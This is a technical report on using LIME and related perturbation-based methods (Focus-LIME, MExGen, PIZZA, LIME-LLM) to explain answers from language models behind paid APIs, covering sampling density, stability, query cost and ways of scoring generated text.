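# Explaining Language Models Behind Paid APIs with LIME: How Perturbation Count and Neighbourhood Size Affect Sparsity, Stability and Cost

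## How LIME explains a single answer from a language model

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) explains one output of a machine-learning model. It makes many copies of the input, each with some parts missing, collects the model's output for every copy, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model has one weight for each part of the input, and these weights are the explanation. The method is "model-agnostic" because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* for classifiers, which sort a text or an image into one of several classes.

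A large language model takes a text, the prompt, and writes a reply. Companies sell access to many of the strongest models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive an answer, and the customer pays for each exchange. The customer cannot look inside the model, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, regard methods like LIME as the only viable way to explain its answers. They also consider the usual form of these methods too expensive to use, because every altered copy of the prompt is another paid exchange.

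### An invented example

An online shop runs a customer-support assistant on a paid language model. One of its prompts has 20 sentences: instructions to the assistant, extracts from the shop's policies, and a message from a customer who wants a refund. The assistant refuses, and the shop wants to know which sentences led to the refusal. It repeatedly sends the prompt with some sentences removed and scores each new answer by how similar it is to the original.

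Only three of the prompt's 20 sentences affect the score. Removing the rule that refunds end 30 days after delivery lowers it by 0.40 on average. Removing the customer's remark about when the parcel arrived lowers it by 0.15, and removing an instruction to keep to the written policy lowers it by 0.06. These effects add up, so a prompt that lacks all three sentences scores 0.61 lower on average than the full prompt. Even when the shop sends the identical prompt repeatedly, the scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2.

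That noise is large compared with two of the three effects. Suppose the shop tests a sentence by comparing one answer to a prompt that includes it with one answer to a prompt that omits it. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the comparison gets the direction of the effect wrong about 8% of the time for the sentence worth 0.40, 30% for the one worth 0.15, and 42% for the one worth 0.06, which is close to chance. LIME instead removes sentences in many different combinations and uses regression to separate their effects, so every answer contributes to the estimate for every sentence.

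### From prompt to weights

LIME first splits the input into features, which are units that it keeps or removes as a whole. In the shop's case, the features are sentences, and the number of features, d, is 20. Ribeiro and colleagues choose features that a person can understand, such as the presence or absence of a word, regardless of how the model represents the text numerically. This choice also limits what an explanation can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent image patches can explain that label, as they point out.

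LIME next draws masks, which are lists of d ones and zeros where a one keeps a feature and a zero removes it. Applying a mask to the prompt produces an altered prompt, called a perturbation. Twenty sentences allow 2²⁰ masks, a little over a million, so LIME draws a random sample of them. In the original Python package, whose source code uithub reproduces, the first sample is the unaltered text. For each further mask, the package picks a number from 1 to d, all equally likely, and removes that many features at random. With 20 sentences as features, about 5% of the paid queries therefore contain none of them.

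The model then answers each perturbation, and each answer must be converted into a number, the score. A classifier already outputs a suitable number, the probability of the class in question. Each perturbation also gets a weight for its closeness to the original, so a prompt with one sentence missing counts for more than a prompt with 15 missing. The package measures closeness by comparing the masks rather than the text, so removing a two-word greeting lowers the weight as much as removing a long policy clause.

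*LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification*, a tutorial for the explanation library Captum, works through one complete data point. The input is a photograph divided into four segments, and the model's top label for it is "television", with a probability of 0.083. The mask 1, 1, 0, 1 blanks out the segment that contains the television, and the label's probability drops to 0.0065. The model's raw output for the label, 3.21, serves as the score, and the closeness weight is 0.97. The mask, score and weight make up one row of data, and LIME repeats the process until it has as many rows as the user asked for. Four segments allow only 16 masks, so Captum's developers could also run all of them. That would be impractical with 20 sentences, which allow more than a million masks.

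LIME fits a surrogate to these rows, which is a simple model that predicts the score from the mask. In practice the surrogate is nearly always linear, so it predicts the score by adding a baseline and a weight for each feature that the mask keeps. A positive weight means that the feature raises the score.

Each weight estimates how much a word raises or lowers the predicted probability. A blog post among the package's files on uithub describes a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. For one newsgroup post, the classifier gives atheism a probability of 0.57, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards atheism. If both words were removed, the probability should fall to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Both words come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion, so the explanation showed that the classifier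 had reached the right answer for a bad reason.

The package can also display the weights as a saliency map, which is the original text with each feature shaded by its weight. It scales the shading to the largest weight in that map, so the strongest feature always appears in full colour, even when all the weights are tiny or only noise. Comparing two maps therefore requires the weights as well as the colours.

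### What the regression minimises

With a linear surrogate, LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼmᵢⱼ)² + Ω(w)

where i runs over the perturbations, from 1 to n, and j runs over the features, from 1 to d. The other symbols are:

- yᵢ, the score for perturbation i;
- mᵢⱼ, which is 1 if perturbation i keeps feature j and 0 if it does not;
- πᵢ, the closeness weight of perturbation i;
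- w₀, the baseline, which is the predicted score with every feature removed;
- wⱼ, the weight of feature j;
- Ω(w), a penalty that grows with the complexity of the explanation.

The sum is a weighted squared error, which is small when the surrogate's predictions match the scores, especially for perturbations close to the original prompt. Ribeiro and colleagues write the same objective more generally as L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where f is the model, g is the surrogate, x is the input and L is any measure of the mismatch between f and g near x. Their closeness weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the perturbation and the original. The kernel width, which they call σ and this report calls h, controls how fast the weight falls as D grows.

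LIME limits an explanation to K features by setting the penalty Ω to zero when at most K weights are nonzero and to infinity otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too much computation, so LIME approximates them with LASSO, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets some of them to exactly zero. It then estimates the weights of the K chosen features by least squares.

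The package offers LASSO but uses ridge regression by default. Ridge regression penalises the squared size of the weights, which shrinks them but rarely makes any of them zero. Under the default settings, the code on uithub fits a ridge regression to all the features, keeps the ten with the largest weights, and fits a second ridge regression to those ten. The explanation is short because a setting caps its length. For the shop's prompt, the package would display ten sentences, at least seven of which would have no effect on the score.

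In the Captum tutorial, an ordinary linear regression on 40 random perturbations gave all four segments of the photograph some weight, with the television at 2.85. A LASSO fit to all 16 masks removed the chairs and the border from the map and gave the television a weight of 2.53. The second map is easier to read, but it depends on the chosen penalty strength, and a stronger penalty would have removed more segments.

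### The defaults of the original package

The settings below come from the documentation of the LIME package for text and from its source code.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Features | Distinct words; removing a word removes every occurrence of it |
| Perturbation count | 5,000, including the unaltered text |
| Displayed features | 10 |
| Distance | Cosine distance between masks, multiplied by 100 |
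| Kernel width | 25 |
| Regression | Ridge, with a penalty strength of 1 |

At this kernel width, a perturbation that keeps half of its features has about half the weight of the original. The code takes the square root of the formula that Ribeiro and colleagues published, so the weights fall more slowly than they would in the paper at the same width. The ridge penalty stays at 1 whatever the perturbation count. It is negligible with 5,000 perturbations but can noticeably shrink the feature weights with 50.

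Other implementations of LIME work differently. ELI5, a second Python implementation, also draws 5,000 samples by default, but it fits a logistic regression and uses cosine similarity directly as the weight, without a kernel. Its weights are on a different scale, so they are not directly comparable with those of the original package. Interpreto, a newer library for text models, generates 100 perturbations and removes each feature with 50% probability. Running LIME with default settings can therefore mean 5,000 queries or 100, depending on the library.

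### What a paid text API changes

Ribeiro and colleagues worked with models that they could run themselves. With 5,000 perturbations, explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took them less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes. A large perturbation count therefore meant some waiting and very little else. The LIME package is designed for the same kind of access, since the user must supply a function that accepts a list of texts and returns a probability for every class. A language model behind a paid API differs in three ways.

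- The provider bills each call. Liu and colleagues put the bill for 50 explanations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at upwards of 100 US dollars, with 1,000 perturbations for each explanation.
- The output is text, and a regression needs numbers. For open-ended questions Liu and colleagues compare the meaning of each new answer with that of the target answer and use the similarity as the score. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to pieces of text, and others do not.
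- The same prompt can produce different answers, because language models commonly pick their words partly at random. With an ordinary classifier the only randomness is in the choice of masks, and a user who fixes the random seed gets the same explanation every time. With a language model a fixed seed repeats the masks but not necessarily the scores.

Liu and colleagues treat their models as deterministic "for simplicity", which is reasonable for setting out a method but leaves out the noise that the shop would meet. The shop could reduce this noise by drawing several answers for each perturbation and averaging their scores. With n perturbations and r answers for each, where r is the repeat count, it pays for n × r calls. A user with little money can afford fewer calls to average out the noise, and has to divide them between new perturbations and repeats of old ones.

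### Three meanings of "neighbourhood size"

LIME explains a model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one input, but writers use "neighbourhood size" for more than one quantity. In the LIME package's documentation, it is the number of samples, described as the "size of the neighborhood to learn the linear model". ELI5's developers use the phrase when discussing the similarity measure, and warn that a neighbourhood of a different size can produce the opposite explanation. They mean how far a perturbation may differ from the original text and still count. Someone who read the warning as advice about the number of samples might pay for thousands more perturbations without fixing the problem.

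Neighbourhood size can also refer to how much of the prompt can change. The shop might keep its instructions and the customer's message fixed and vary only five policy sentences. That leaves 32 possible masks, few enough to try them all, but the result describes only how those five sentences affect the answer when the other 15 are present.

| Quantity | Term used here | What changes when it shrinks |
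|---|---|---|
| Number of altered prompts for one explanation | Perturbation count (n) | There is less data for the regression |
| How far a perturbation can depart from the original before it loses most of its weight | Kernel width (h) | The regression relies more on prompts with few features missing |
| Features that may vary while the rest of the prompt stays fixed | Active features | There are fewer weights to estimate |

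ELI5 has a separate setting that limits how many features any single mask can remove. This keeps every perturbation near the original, much as a narrow kernel does, but all the features can still vary from one perturbation to the next, and all of them still need a weight.

### Sparse, stable and true to the model

Sparsity is how few features have a non-zero weight. Stability is how little the explanation changes between runs on the same prompt. Fidelity is how well the surrogate predicts the model's scores on masks not used to fit it. Faithfulness is how well the weights reflect what changes the model's output.

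A sparse map is easy to read, but the cap of ten features would produce a short list even from pure noise. Explanations can also vary between runs, even when the model always returns the same output for the same input. One of the package's own tests on uithub explains the same text with two random seeds and passes only if the two sets of weights differ. A difference in the last decimal place would be enough to pass, so the test doesn't show how much the weights vary. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found serious instability with images. Two runs on one picture, with 16,384 perturbations each, had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 1 means complete agreement. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the closeness weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but Tan and colleagues trace the instability to those weights, which were so small in their setting that most perturbations hardly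 counted. Their formula uses a different distance from the text package, and the package's default weights for text are far larger, so the result does not carry over directly.

Liu and colleagues define fidelity as the average agreement between model and surrogate over perturbations from the neighbourhood. The package reports a related figure, R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate accounts for, but calculates it on the same perturbations used to fit the surrogate. This overestimates fidelity when there are few perturbations. A linear model for the shop's prompt has 21 numbers to adjust, a baseline and 20 weights, so without a penalty it can generally match any 21 scores exactly, including their noise.

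Ribeiro and colleagues use "locally faithful" for roughly what fidelity means here. A surrogate can predict fairly well and still mislead about individual features. Suppose a different prompt has two sentences that state the same refund rule, and the score is 1 if at least one is present and 0 if both are missing. If the four combinations occur equally often and carry equal weight, the best linear surrogate gives each sentence a weight of 0.5 and accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the score. A reader of the map would expect the score to fall by 0.5 when either sentence is removed, but the shop could delete either one and the assistant would still refuse.

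## Choosing the parts of the prompt to score

The surrogate was wrong about the two copies of the refund rule because each copy was a separate feature. If the shop used passages as features and both copies were in the same passage, every mask would keep or remove both. The passage would then get a weight of 1, which matches the effect of deleting it. The choice of features also determines the feature count, d, and therefore how many weights the regression must estimate from a limited number of answers.

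### Words, sentences and passages

If each of the shop's 20 sentences has 20 words, the prompt has 400 word-level features. Scoring each word could show that the assistant relied on the "30" in "30 days after delivery". But the effect of most words depends on the words around them. Removing "days" may damage the rule as much as removing the number, and removing a "not" can reverse a rule instead of deleting it. Masking half the words also leaves text that no customer or policy writer would produce, and the model's answer to it may have little to do with the original refusal.

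Deleting whole sentences mostly leaves readable text, apart from the odd pronoun that no longer refers to anything, and requires estimating only 20 weights. However, the map cannot show which part of a long sentence mattered. Passages need even fewer weights, but each weight is the net effect of everything in the passage. If one passage contains both the 30-day limit and an exception that favours the customer, their effects can cancel out, making the passage look irrelevant.

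An explanation can also mix levels. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that divides a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It finds phrases by parsing each sentence's grammar, and caps them at ten tokens (words or parts of words). If a prompt contains several retrieved documents, each can be a unit at the top level. Users can also mark text that should get no weight, such as punctuation or the fixed wording of a template. This lowers the feature count without losing detail elsewhere. However, the framework's developers usually exclude standing instructions to the model, which in the shop's case would hide the instruction worth 0.06.

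In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no statistically significant preference between maps that marked phrases inside the strongest sentences (preferred by 56%) and maps that marked whole sentences (44%).

### Sample density

Sample density is the perturbation count divided by the feature count, n/d. The same 1,000 perturbations give very different densities at different levels of detail:

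| Features | Feature count (d) | Density with 1,000 perturbations | Perturbations needed for a density of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences of the shop's prompt | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Words of the shop's prompt | 400 | 2.5 | 20,000 |
| Words of a 6,000-word contract | 6,000 | 0.17 | 300,000 |

These figures count every occurrence of a word separately, unlike the original LIME package, which would have fewer features and a somewhat higher density.

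For the contract, the regression has 6,001 numbers to adjust but only 1,000 scores. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights fit those scores perfectly, so the set the user sees depends on the penalty. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution dilution" for what happens when there are too few perturbations per feature and the weights become indistinguishable from noise. Density is only a rough guide to this problem because it doesn't account for the noise in the scores or the size of the effects.

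### Focus-LIME: narrowing a document with a cheaper model

Focus-LIME raises the density by varying fewer words. It uses two models, the expensive target model that the user wants to explain and a proxy model that is cheap enough to query many times.

The first stage queries only the proxy model. The method divides the document into paragraphs, runs LIME on them with the proxy model, and keeps the paragraphs with the largest weights. It then divides those paragraphs into sentences and repeats the process until the remaining text is short enough or the method reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

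In the second stage, the method queries the target model. For each perturbation, it keeps each surviving word with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, and leaves the rest of the document unchanged. A weighted linear regression then estimates weights for the surviving words alone. If 100 words of the contract survive, 1,000 perturbations give a density of 10 instead of 0.17. Each query is still nearly as long as the full contract, so the saving comes from sending fewer queries.

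Liu and colleagues tested the method on yes/no questions about legal contracts, from a dataset called CUAD, and about scientific papers, from one called Qasper. The target models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. For comparison they ran plain LIME on the full documents, with 1,000 perturbations for each explanation, and a version that used only the proxy model, with 10,000. They judged each explanation by a deletion test: remove the words with the largest weights and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. The results for contracts with GPT-4o were:

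| Method | Fall after removing 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | Average over 1 to 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LIME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy model only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME with a proxy model | 0.221 | 0.452 | 0.753 | 0.481 |
| Focus-LIME without a proxy model | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.761 | 0.489 |

Focus-LIME averaged 0.524 on contracts with DeepSeek V3 and 0.287 on scientific papers with either target model. Both baselines scored zero throughout.

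A score of exactly zero is odd, because removing 100 words should have moved a smoothly varying probability at least slightly, even if the words were chosen badly. Zeros for two models, two datasets and every cut-off suggest that the test registered little more than whether the answer flipped from yes to no, or that the probabilities were so close to 1 that small changes disappeared. A hundred words are less than 2% of a 6,000-word contract, so a random list of 100 words might well have scored zero too. The test therefore shows that Focus-LIME found words that matter, but it doesn't measure how bad the other maps were. The proxy-only version may have failed for lack of data rather than because the proxy model behaves differently from the target, since even 10,000 perturbations give a density of only 1.7 on such a contract.

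The last row of the table helps show how well the proxy model narrowed the contracts, but Liu and colleagues describe that variant in two ways. In their introduction, the target model does the narrowing itself. In their list of baselines, the variant skips the narrowing and perturbs the full document. The first description fits the numbers better, because the second would make the variant almost the same as plain LIME, which scored zero. If the first is right, a cheap model narrowed the contracts about as well as GPT-4o did. A smaller discrepancy is that the second proxy model they tried has 14 billion parameters in their text and 32 billion in their tables.

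They also compared the explanations with passages that lawyers had marked as the evidence for each answer. When the list of top words was twice as long as the marked passage, it contained 91% of the marked words. This helps someone find the relevant clause, though a model can base the right answer on different words than a lawyer would.

Narrowing helped less on short texts. On film reviews averaging 228 words, Liu and colleagues repeatedly held the least important word fixed and ran LIME again. The best set of active words from these runs improved the deletion score by 11.4% on average, and by 32.2% when they removed only the top ten words. They compared the starting point with the best of many alternatives, so some gain would appear even if narrowing had no real effect.

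Another weakness of the method is that a word the proxy model discards stays in every later prompt, so it can never get a weight, however many times the target model is queried. For example, if the proxy model discards only one copy of the shop's duplicated refund rule, that copy is present in every perturbation. The assistant then refuses every time, and the other copy gets a weight of zero.

### MExGen: splitting only the strongest units

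MExGen also works from coarse to fine, but it can use the target model alone. It first gives a weight to each large unit, such as a sentence. It then splits the few units with the largest weights into phrases or words and leaves the rest whole, so the next round has both long and short features. Users can limit how many units are split and set a minimum weight for splitting. For larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split the top quarter of the sentences when explaining summaries, and only the top sentence when explaining answers to questions about a single paragraph.

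Their version of LIME, called C-LIME, limits queries by setting the number of perturbations to five or ten times the number of features instead of using a fixed default. Each mask removes at most two or three units, so every perturbation stays close to the original. With larger models, they use even fewer queries in the first round by removing one sentence at a time and recording how far the score falls. This method, called leave-one-out, needs only one query per sentence.

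For the shop, the first round would take 20 queries. The top quarter is five sentences. If each splits into four phrases, the second round has 35 features, made up of 20 phrases and the 15 remaining sentences. At five queries per feature, the second round needs 175 queries, which brings the total to 195, not counting the original answer. Scoring all 400 words at the same rate would take 2,000 queries.

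In deletion tests on a small summarisation model, C-LIME did clearly better than the Captum library's version of LIME, which received the same features and at least as many queries. Leave-one-out came close to C-LIME. When Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, summarised news articles, the area under the deletion curve was 22.4 for C-LIME and 22.1 for leave-one-out (higher is better). A user with a small budget might conclude that leave-one-out is good enough.

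That conclusion depends on repeatable answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set their models to choose the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness. The shop's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and leave-one-out bases each weight on a single noisy answer. If the noise is normally distributed, the refund rule would reach the top five sentences about 88% of the time, but the remark about the parcel, worth 0.15, would do so only about 46% of the time. When the remark missed the top five, the second round would not score its parts separately, but the whole sentence would still have a weight. MExGen's mistake would therefore be less serious than a wrong cut in Focus-LIME, which removes the text from the explanation.

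Duplicates also distort leave-one-out scores. The method never removes both copies of the refund rule at once, so it gives each a weight of zero, whereas LIME gave each 0.5.

### PIZZA: splitting wherever the score moves

In 2024, the AI interpretability company Leap Laboratories released PIZZA, an open-source library for models behind APIs. It can perturb every token or word in turn, or use hierarchical perturbation, a method designed for images (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021, *Believe The HiPe*).

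Hierarchical perturbation starts by perturbing large, overlapping chunks of the input one at a time. It then sets a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values in the saliency map so far. It splits the chunks that meet the threshold into smaller overlapping chunks and repeats the process until the chunks reach a minimum size or none meets the threshold. The method does not fit a regression or use random masks.

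The threshold makes the method fast, but it can hide moderate effects. Suppose the three sentences that matter to the shop are in separate chunks, the scores have no noise, and some other chunk has no effect. The largest fall in score is 0.40, so the threshold is 0.20, and the method splits only the chunk with the refund rule. The sentences with effects of 0.15 and 0.06 remain inside large, faintly shaded blocks.

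One of Leap's examples seems to show such blocks. In the prompt, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils" and John then enters the room. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had to say in one word what John thinks is in the box, and it answered wrongly. In the map, "apple" scored 0.36 and "word", from the instruction to answer in one word, scored 0.31. Nearly every token in the sentence about the label scored 0.09, and nine tokens in a row shortly after it scored exactly 0.03. Chunks that never split would be expected to give identical values, so these scores are not evidence that each of those tokens has the same small effect. Leap's team took the instruction's high score as a hint and changed the instruction, which improved the answer and was a better check than the map itself.

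The number of queries hierarchical perturbation needs is hard to predict. Perturbing one token at a time takes as many queries as there are tokens, and perturbing one word at a time takes about a quarter fewer. If only a tenth of the tokens matter, hierarchical perturbation can take a fraction of that number. In the worst case, where the threshold is zero and every token matters, Leap reports that it takes four times as many queries as there are tokens, or more. This is because halving a text repeatedly down to single tokens produces about twice as many chunks as there are tokens, and overlapping the chunks by half roughly doubles that. A 6,000-word contract has about 8,000 tokens, so the worst case is about 32,000 queries, compared with 6,000 for perturbing one word at a time. A noisy score brings the number of queries closer to the worst case, because random drops in the score can put irrelevant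 chunks above the threshold.

The method has been tested more on photographs, where Cooper and colleagues needed less than a second per map, compared with about 26 seconds for a method that used 8,000 random masks. The strongest point of the map fell on the right object 54.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the slower method. They also point out that, because the method perturbs one region at a time, it misses features in different places whose combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The shop's two copies of the refund rule are an example if they are far apart in the prompt.

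PIZZA also has to divide text for closed models using the tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, because Leap had no access to the way closed models divide text into tokens. It split the word "pencils" into three features: "pen", "cil" and "s". Working with whole words avoids this problem and takes fewer queries.

AttriBoT (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several of these cost-saving techniques to approximate leave-one-out scores. It scores larger parts of the prompt before smaller ones and uses smaller models as stand-ins. It also reuses the model's internal calculations from one query to the next, which a customer of a text-only API cannot do directly.

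### Deletion, placeholders and rewriting

All of these methods also need a rule for what replaces a removed feature in a perturbation. The simplest is to delete the feature and close the gap, as MExGen does. PIZZA can do the same, or it can insert a fixed replacement token or swap each token for a similar one.

A placeholder such as "[removed]" keeps the rest of the text in position and makes the gap visible, but a language model may respond to the gap itself. If the shop deletes the remark about when the parcel arrived, the assistant might ask for the date. If the shop replaces the remark with a placeholder, the assistant might say that part of the message is missing. Both answers differ from the original refusal, but the placeholder partly causes the second difference.

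A third choice is infilling, in which a language model writes new text for the gap so that the prompt still reads naturally. The weight then measures the effect of the refund rule compared with its replacement, whereas deletion measures the effect of having the rule at all. If the infilling model replaces the 30-day limit with a 60-day limit, a customer who wrote after 90 days would be refused under both, so the rule would seem unimportant.

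Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, make the strongest case for infilling. They argue that deletion turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", a fragment for which a classifier trained on natural sentences gives unreliable outputs. Their method produces one new text per mask, and the infilling model may fill the gaps but must not change the kept words. This restriction is meant to avoid a problem with LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely. A paraphrase can change the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so the regression cannot separate their effects on the score.

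LIME-LLM generates 20 texts for each explanation, half meant to preserve the classifier's original label and half meant to change it. To change the label, LIME-LLM preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and instructs the infilling model not to replace them with synonyms.

The test used 50 short texts from each of three datasets: film-review sentences, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. The models being explained were BERT classifiers, small models that output a probability for each label. Mihaila and colleagues compared the weights with the words people had marked as the reason for the label. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

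| Dataset | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hateful and offensive posts (HateXplain) | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) | 0.255 | 0.598 |

These are gains of 34%, 87% and 135%, but the two largest are measured against LIME scores far below chance. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the low scores to broken text providing no signal, but weights without any signal would score about 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 on the ungrammatical sentences barely changed over 30 random seeds, which means that it consistently ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing the sign of its weights would raise its scores to about 0.745 on the ungrammatical sentences and 0.664 on the posts, higher than LIME-LLM on both. Until someone explains why the rankings were reversed, the film reviews are the fairest of the three comparisons.

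Even there, part of the gain may come from the infilling model itself. It has access to the label each text should have, and the method steers it towards words that seem important. A capable language model is likely to pick the same sentiment words as people would, whatever the classifier relies on. The infilling model also made a considerable difference to the results. On film reviews, the score for the same classifier was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1.

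Infilling needs calls beyond those to the model being explained. Mihaila and colleagues kept the number down by requesting all 20 texts at once, so 150 explanations took 150 extra calls. LLiMe took 3,550, or about 24 per explanation. If the shop wanted 1,000 perturbations of its prompt, it would need 50 extra calls at 20 texts per call, or 1,000 if it requested them one at a time. The length of the output could be a bigger obstacle. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a batch of 20 short texts averaged about 1,800 tokens. Writing out 1,000 full versions of the shop's 400-word prompt would take 400,000 words.

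Infilling models can also refuse to generate replacement text. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

Infilling would help the shop least if its features are sentences, since deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text. Even with words as features, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no measurable benefit from filling the gaps with BERT instead of leaving them empty. BERT is much worse at generating text than the models used in LIME-LLM, so better infilling might still help. LIME-LLM has been tested only on short texts and on classifiers, and its results may not hold for long prompts and written answers.

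## Turning generated text into a number

Whatever replaces a removed sentence, the shop must still decide how to score the answers, and that choice determines what the weights mean. The map highlights the sentences that affect what the score measures, which could be the answer's wording or the decision it gives.

Suppose the assistant's original answer is "We cannot refund this order because the 30-day limit has passed." Three perturbations produce three new answers:

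| New answer | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Entailment | Still a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your purchase is too old for a refund." | 0.11 | Fairly high | The original implies it, but not the reverse | Yes |
| "We can refund this order because the 30-day limit has not passed." | 0.87 | High | Contradiction | No |
| "We cannot refund this order because the item was on sale." | 0.64 | High | Neither implies the other | Yes |

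Word overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and two texts are similar if their lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. Entailment means one text implies another. The overlap figures are exact, while the embedding and entailment entries are what one would expect from common models.

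The answer that reverses the decision has the highest overlap, and the faithful paraphrase has the lowest. Embeddings work better for the paraphrase but can still place the reversal close to the original, because the topic and most of the words are the same. A simple refusal label classifies both correctly but doesn't capture the new reason in the third answer.

### The log-probability of the original answer

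Another approach ignores the new answer and measures how likely the model would be to repeat the original one. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. For an altered prompt x and an original answer with ℓ tokens, y₁ to y_ℓ, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

This score is the average log-probability of the original tokens, each calculated as if the model had already written the ones before it. If the refusal has 12 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9 under the full prompt, the score is −0.11. If removing the refund rule lowers each probability to 0.6, the score falls to −0.51. The probability of the whole answer would fall from 0.28 to 0.002, and further deletions could hardly lower it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prefer logarithms because they tend to respond more linearly to changes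 in the prompt, which suits a linear surrogate. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long.

This score has no sampling noise because it comes from the model's probabilities rather than one random answer. It can also detect a change too small to alter the text. Its main weakness is that paraphrasing can lower it. If an altered prompt makes "Sorry" the likely first word, the probability of "We" might drop from 0.9 to 0.05. The score would then fall to −0.35 even if the other 11 tokens kept their probabilities and the assistant still refused. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) warns that LIME can mistake such a change in wording for a loss of content.

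The API must also accept an answer supplied by the customer and return the probability of each token in it. A list of the most likely tokens at each position is usually not enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the original token may have become too unlikely to appear in the list. Also, once the new answer differs from the original, the later probabilities depend on different preceding words. ContextCite, another adaptation of LIME, needs the same access.

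### What current APIs return

OpenAI's newest models restrict log-probabilities because of reasoning, the text a model generates for itself before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that value, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two offer no log-probabilities. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

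Even where the log-probability settings work, they apply only to the model's own output. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes log-probabilities for each token the model returns, with up to 20 alternatives per position, but lists no setting for scoring an answer the customer supplies. One setting accepts expected text, but its purpose is to speed up the reply.

Whether Google's Gemini returns log-probabilities depends on the interface. In an undated forum thread, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them through Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface. A reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them, but did not cover Google's own interface. For Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or any other model, one test request will show whether log-probabilities are returned and for which tokens.

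Some services do score supplied text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used an IBM service to query Granite-3.3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When they set the maximum output length to zero and requested log-probabilities, the service returned them for the input. A user can therefore put the original answer at the end of the input and read its score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could not reliably get log-probabilities for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model.

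If the shop's assistant normally reasons before it replies, a map made with reasoning switched off to obtain log-probabilities explains a different configuration, which may rely on different sentences. Even if a reasoning model returned log-probabilities, each one would depend on the reasoning the model happened to generate in that run, so the score would again be random.

### The probability of a single token

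If the API returns probabilities only for the model's own output, the user can make the output one token long. The shop could replace the request for a reply with the question "Is this customer entitled to a refund? Answer yes or no." The score is then the probability of "no", which should be in the model's list of likely first tokens. Spellings such as "No" and "no" can be separate tokens, so the shop should add their probabilities.

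When a probability is close to 0 or 1, even a large effect barely changes it. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "no" from 0.999 to 0.99, the score barely moves, although "yes" has become about ten times as likely. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), show the change more clearly, falling from 6.9 to 4.6. If "no" drops out of the 20 listed tokens, the shop knows only an upper limit on its probability.

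A larger problem is that the direct question changes the task, and the map explains only the one-word answer. The assistant might answer "no" to that question because of the 30-day rule, but refuse in its ordinary reply because its instructions require it to keep to the written policy.

Forcing the answer into a fixed format can also remove the probabilities. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that the API reliably returned log-probabilities for classification labels without OpenAI's structured output feature, but returned an empty list with it switched on. The report concerns older models, but a one-token score depends on getting log-probabilities together with structured output.

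### Scores that need only text

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested five scores that compare the new answer with the original and require only text from the API. All five use a small helper model, which the user can run locally.

- **Embedding similarity** compares one embedding for each answer. A changed number or a "not" can have little effect on it.
- **BERTScore** gives each token an embedding that reflects its context, matches the tokens of the two answers, and summarises how well they match. It recognises synonyms but still rewards similar wording.
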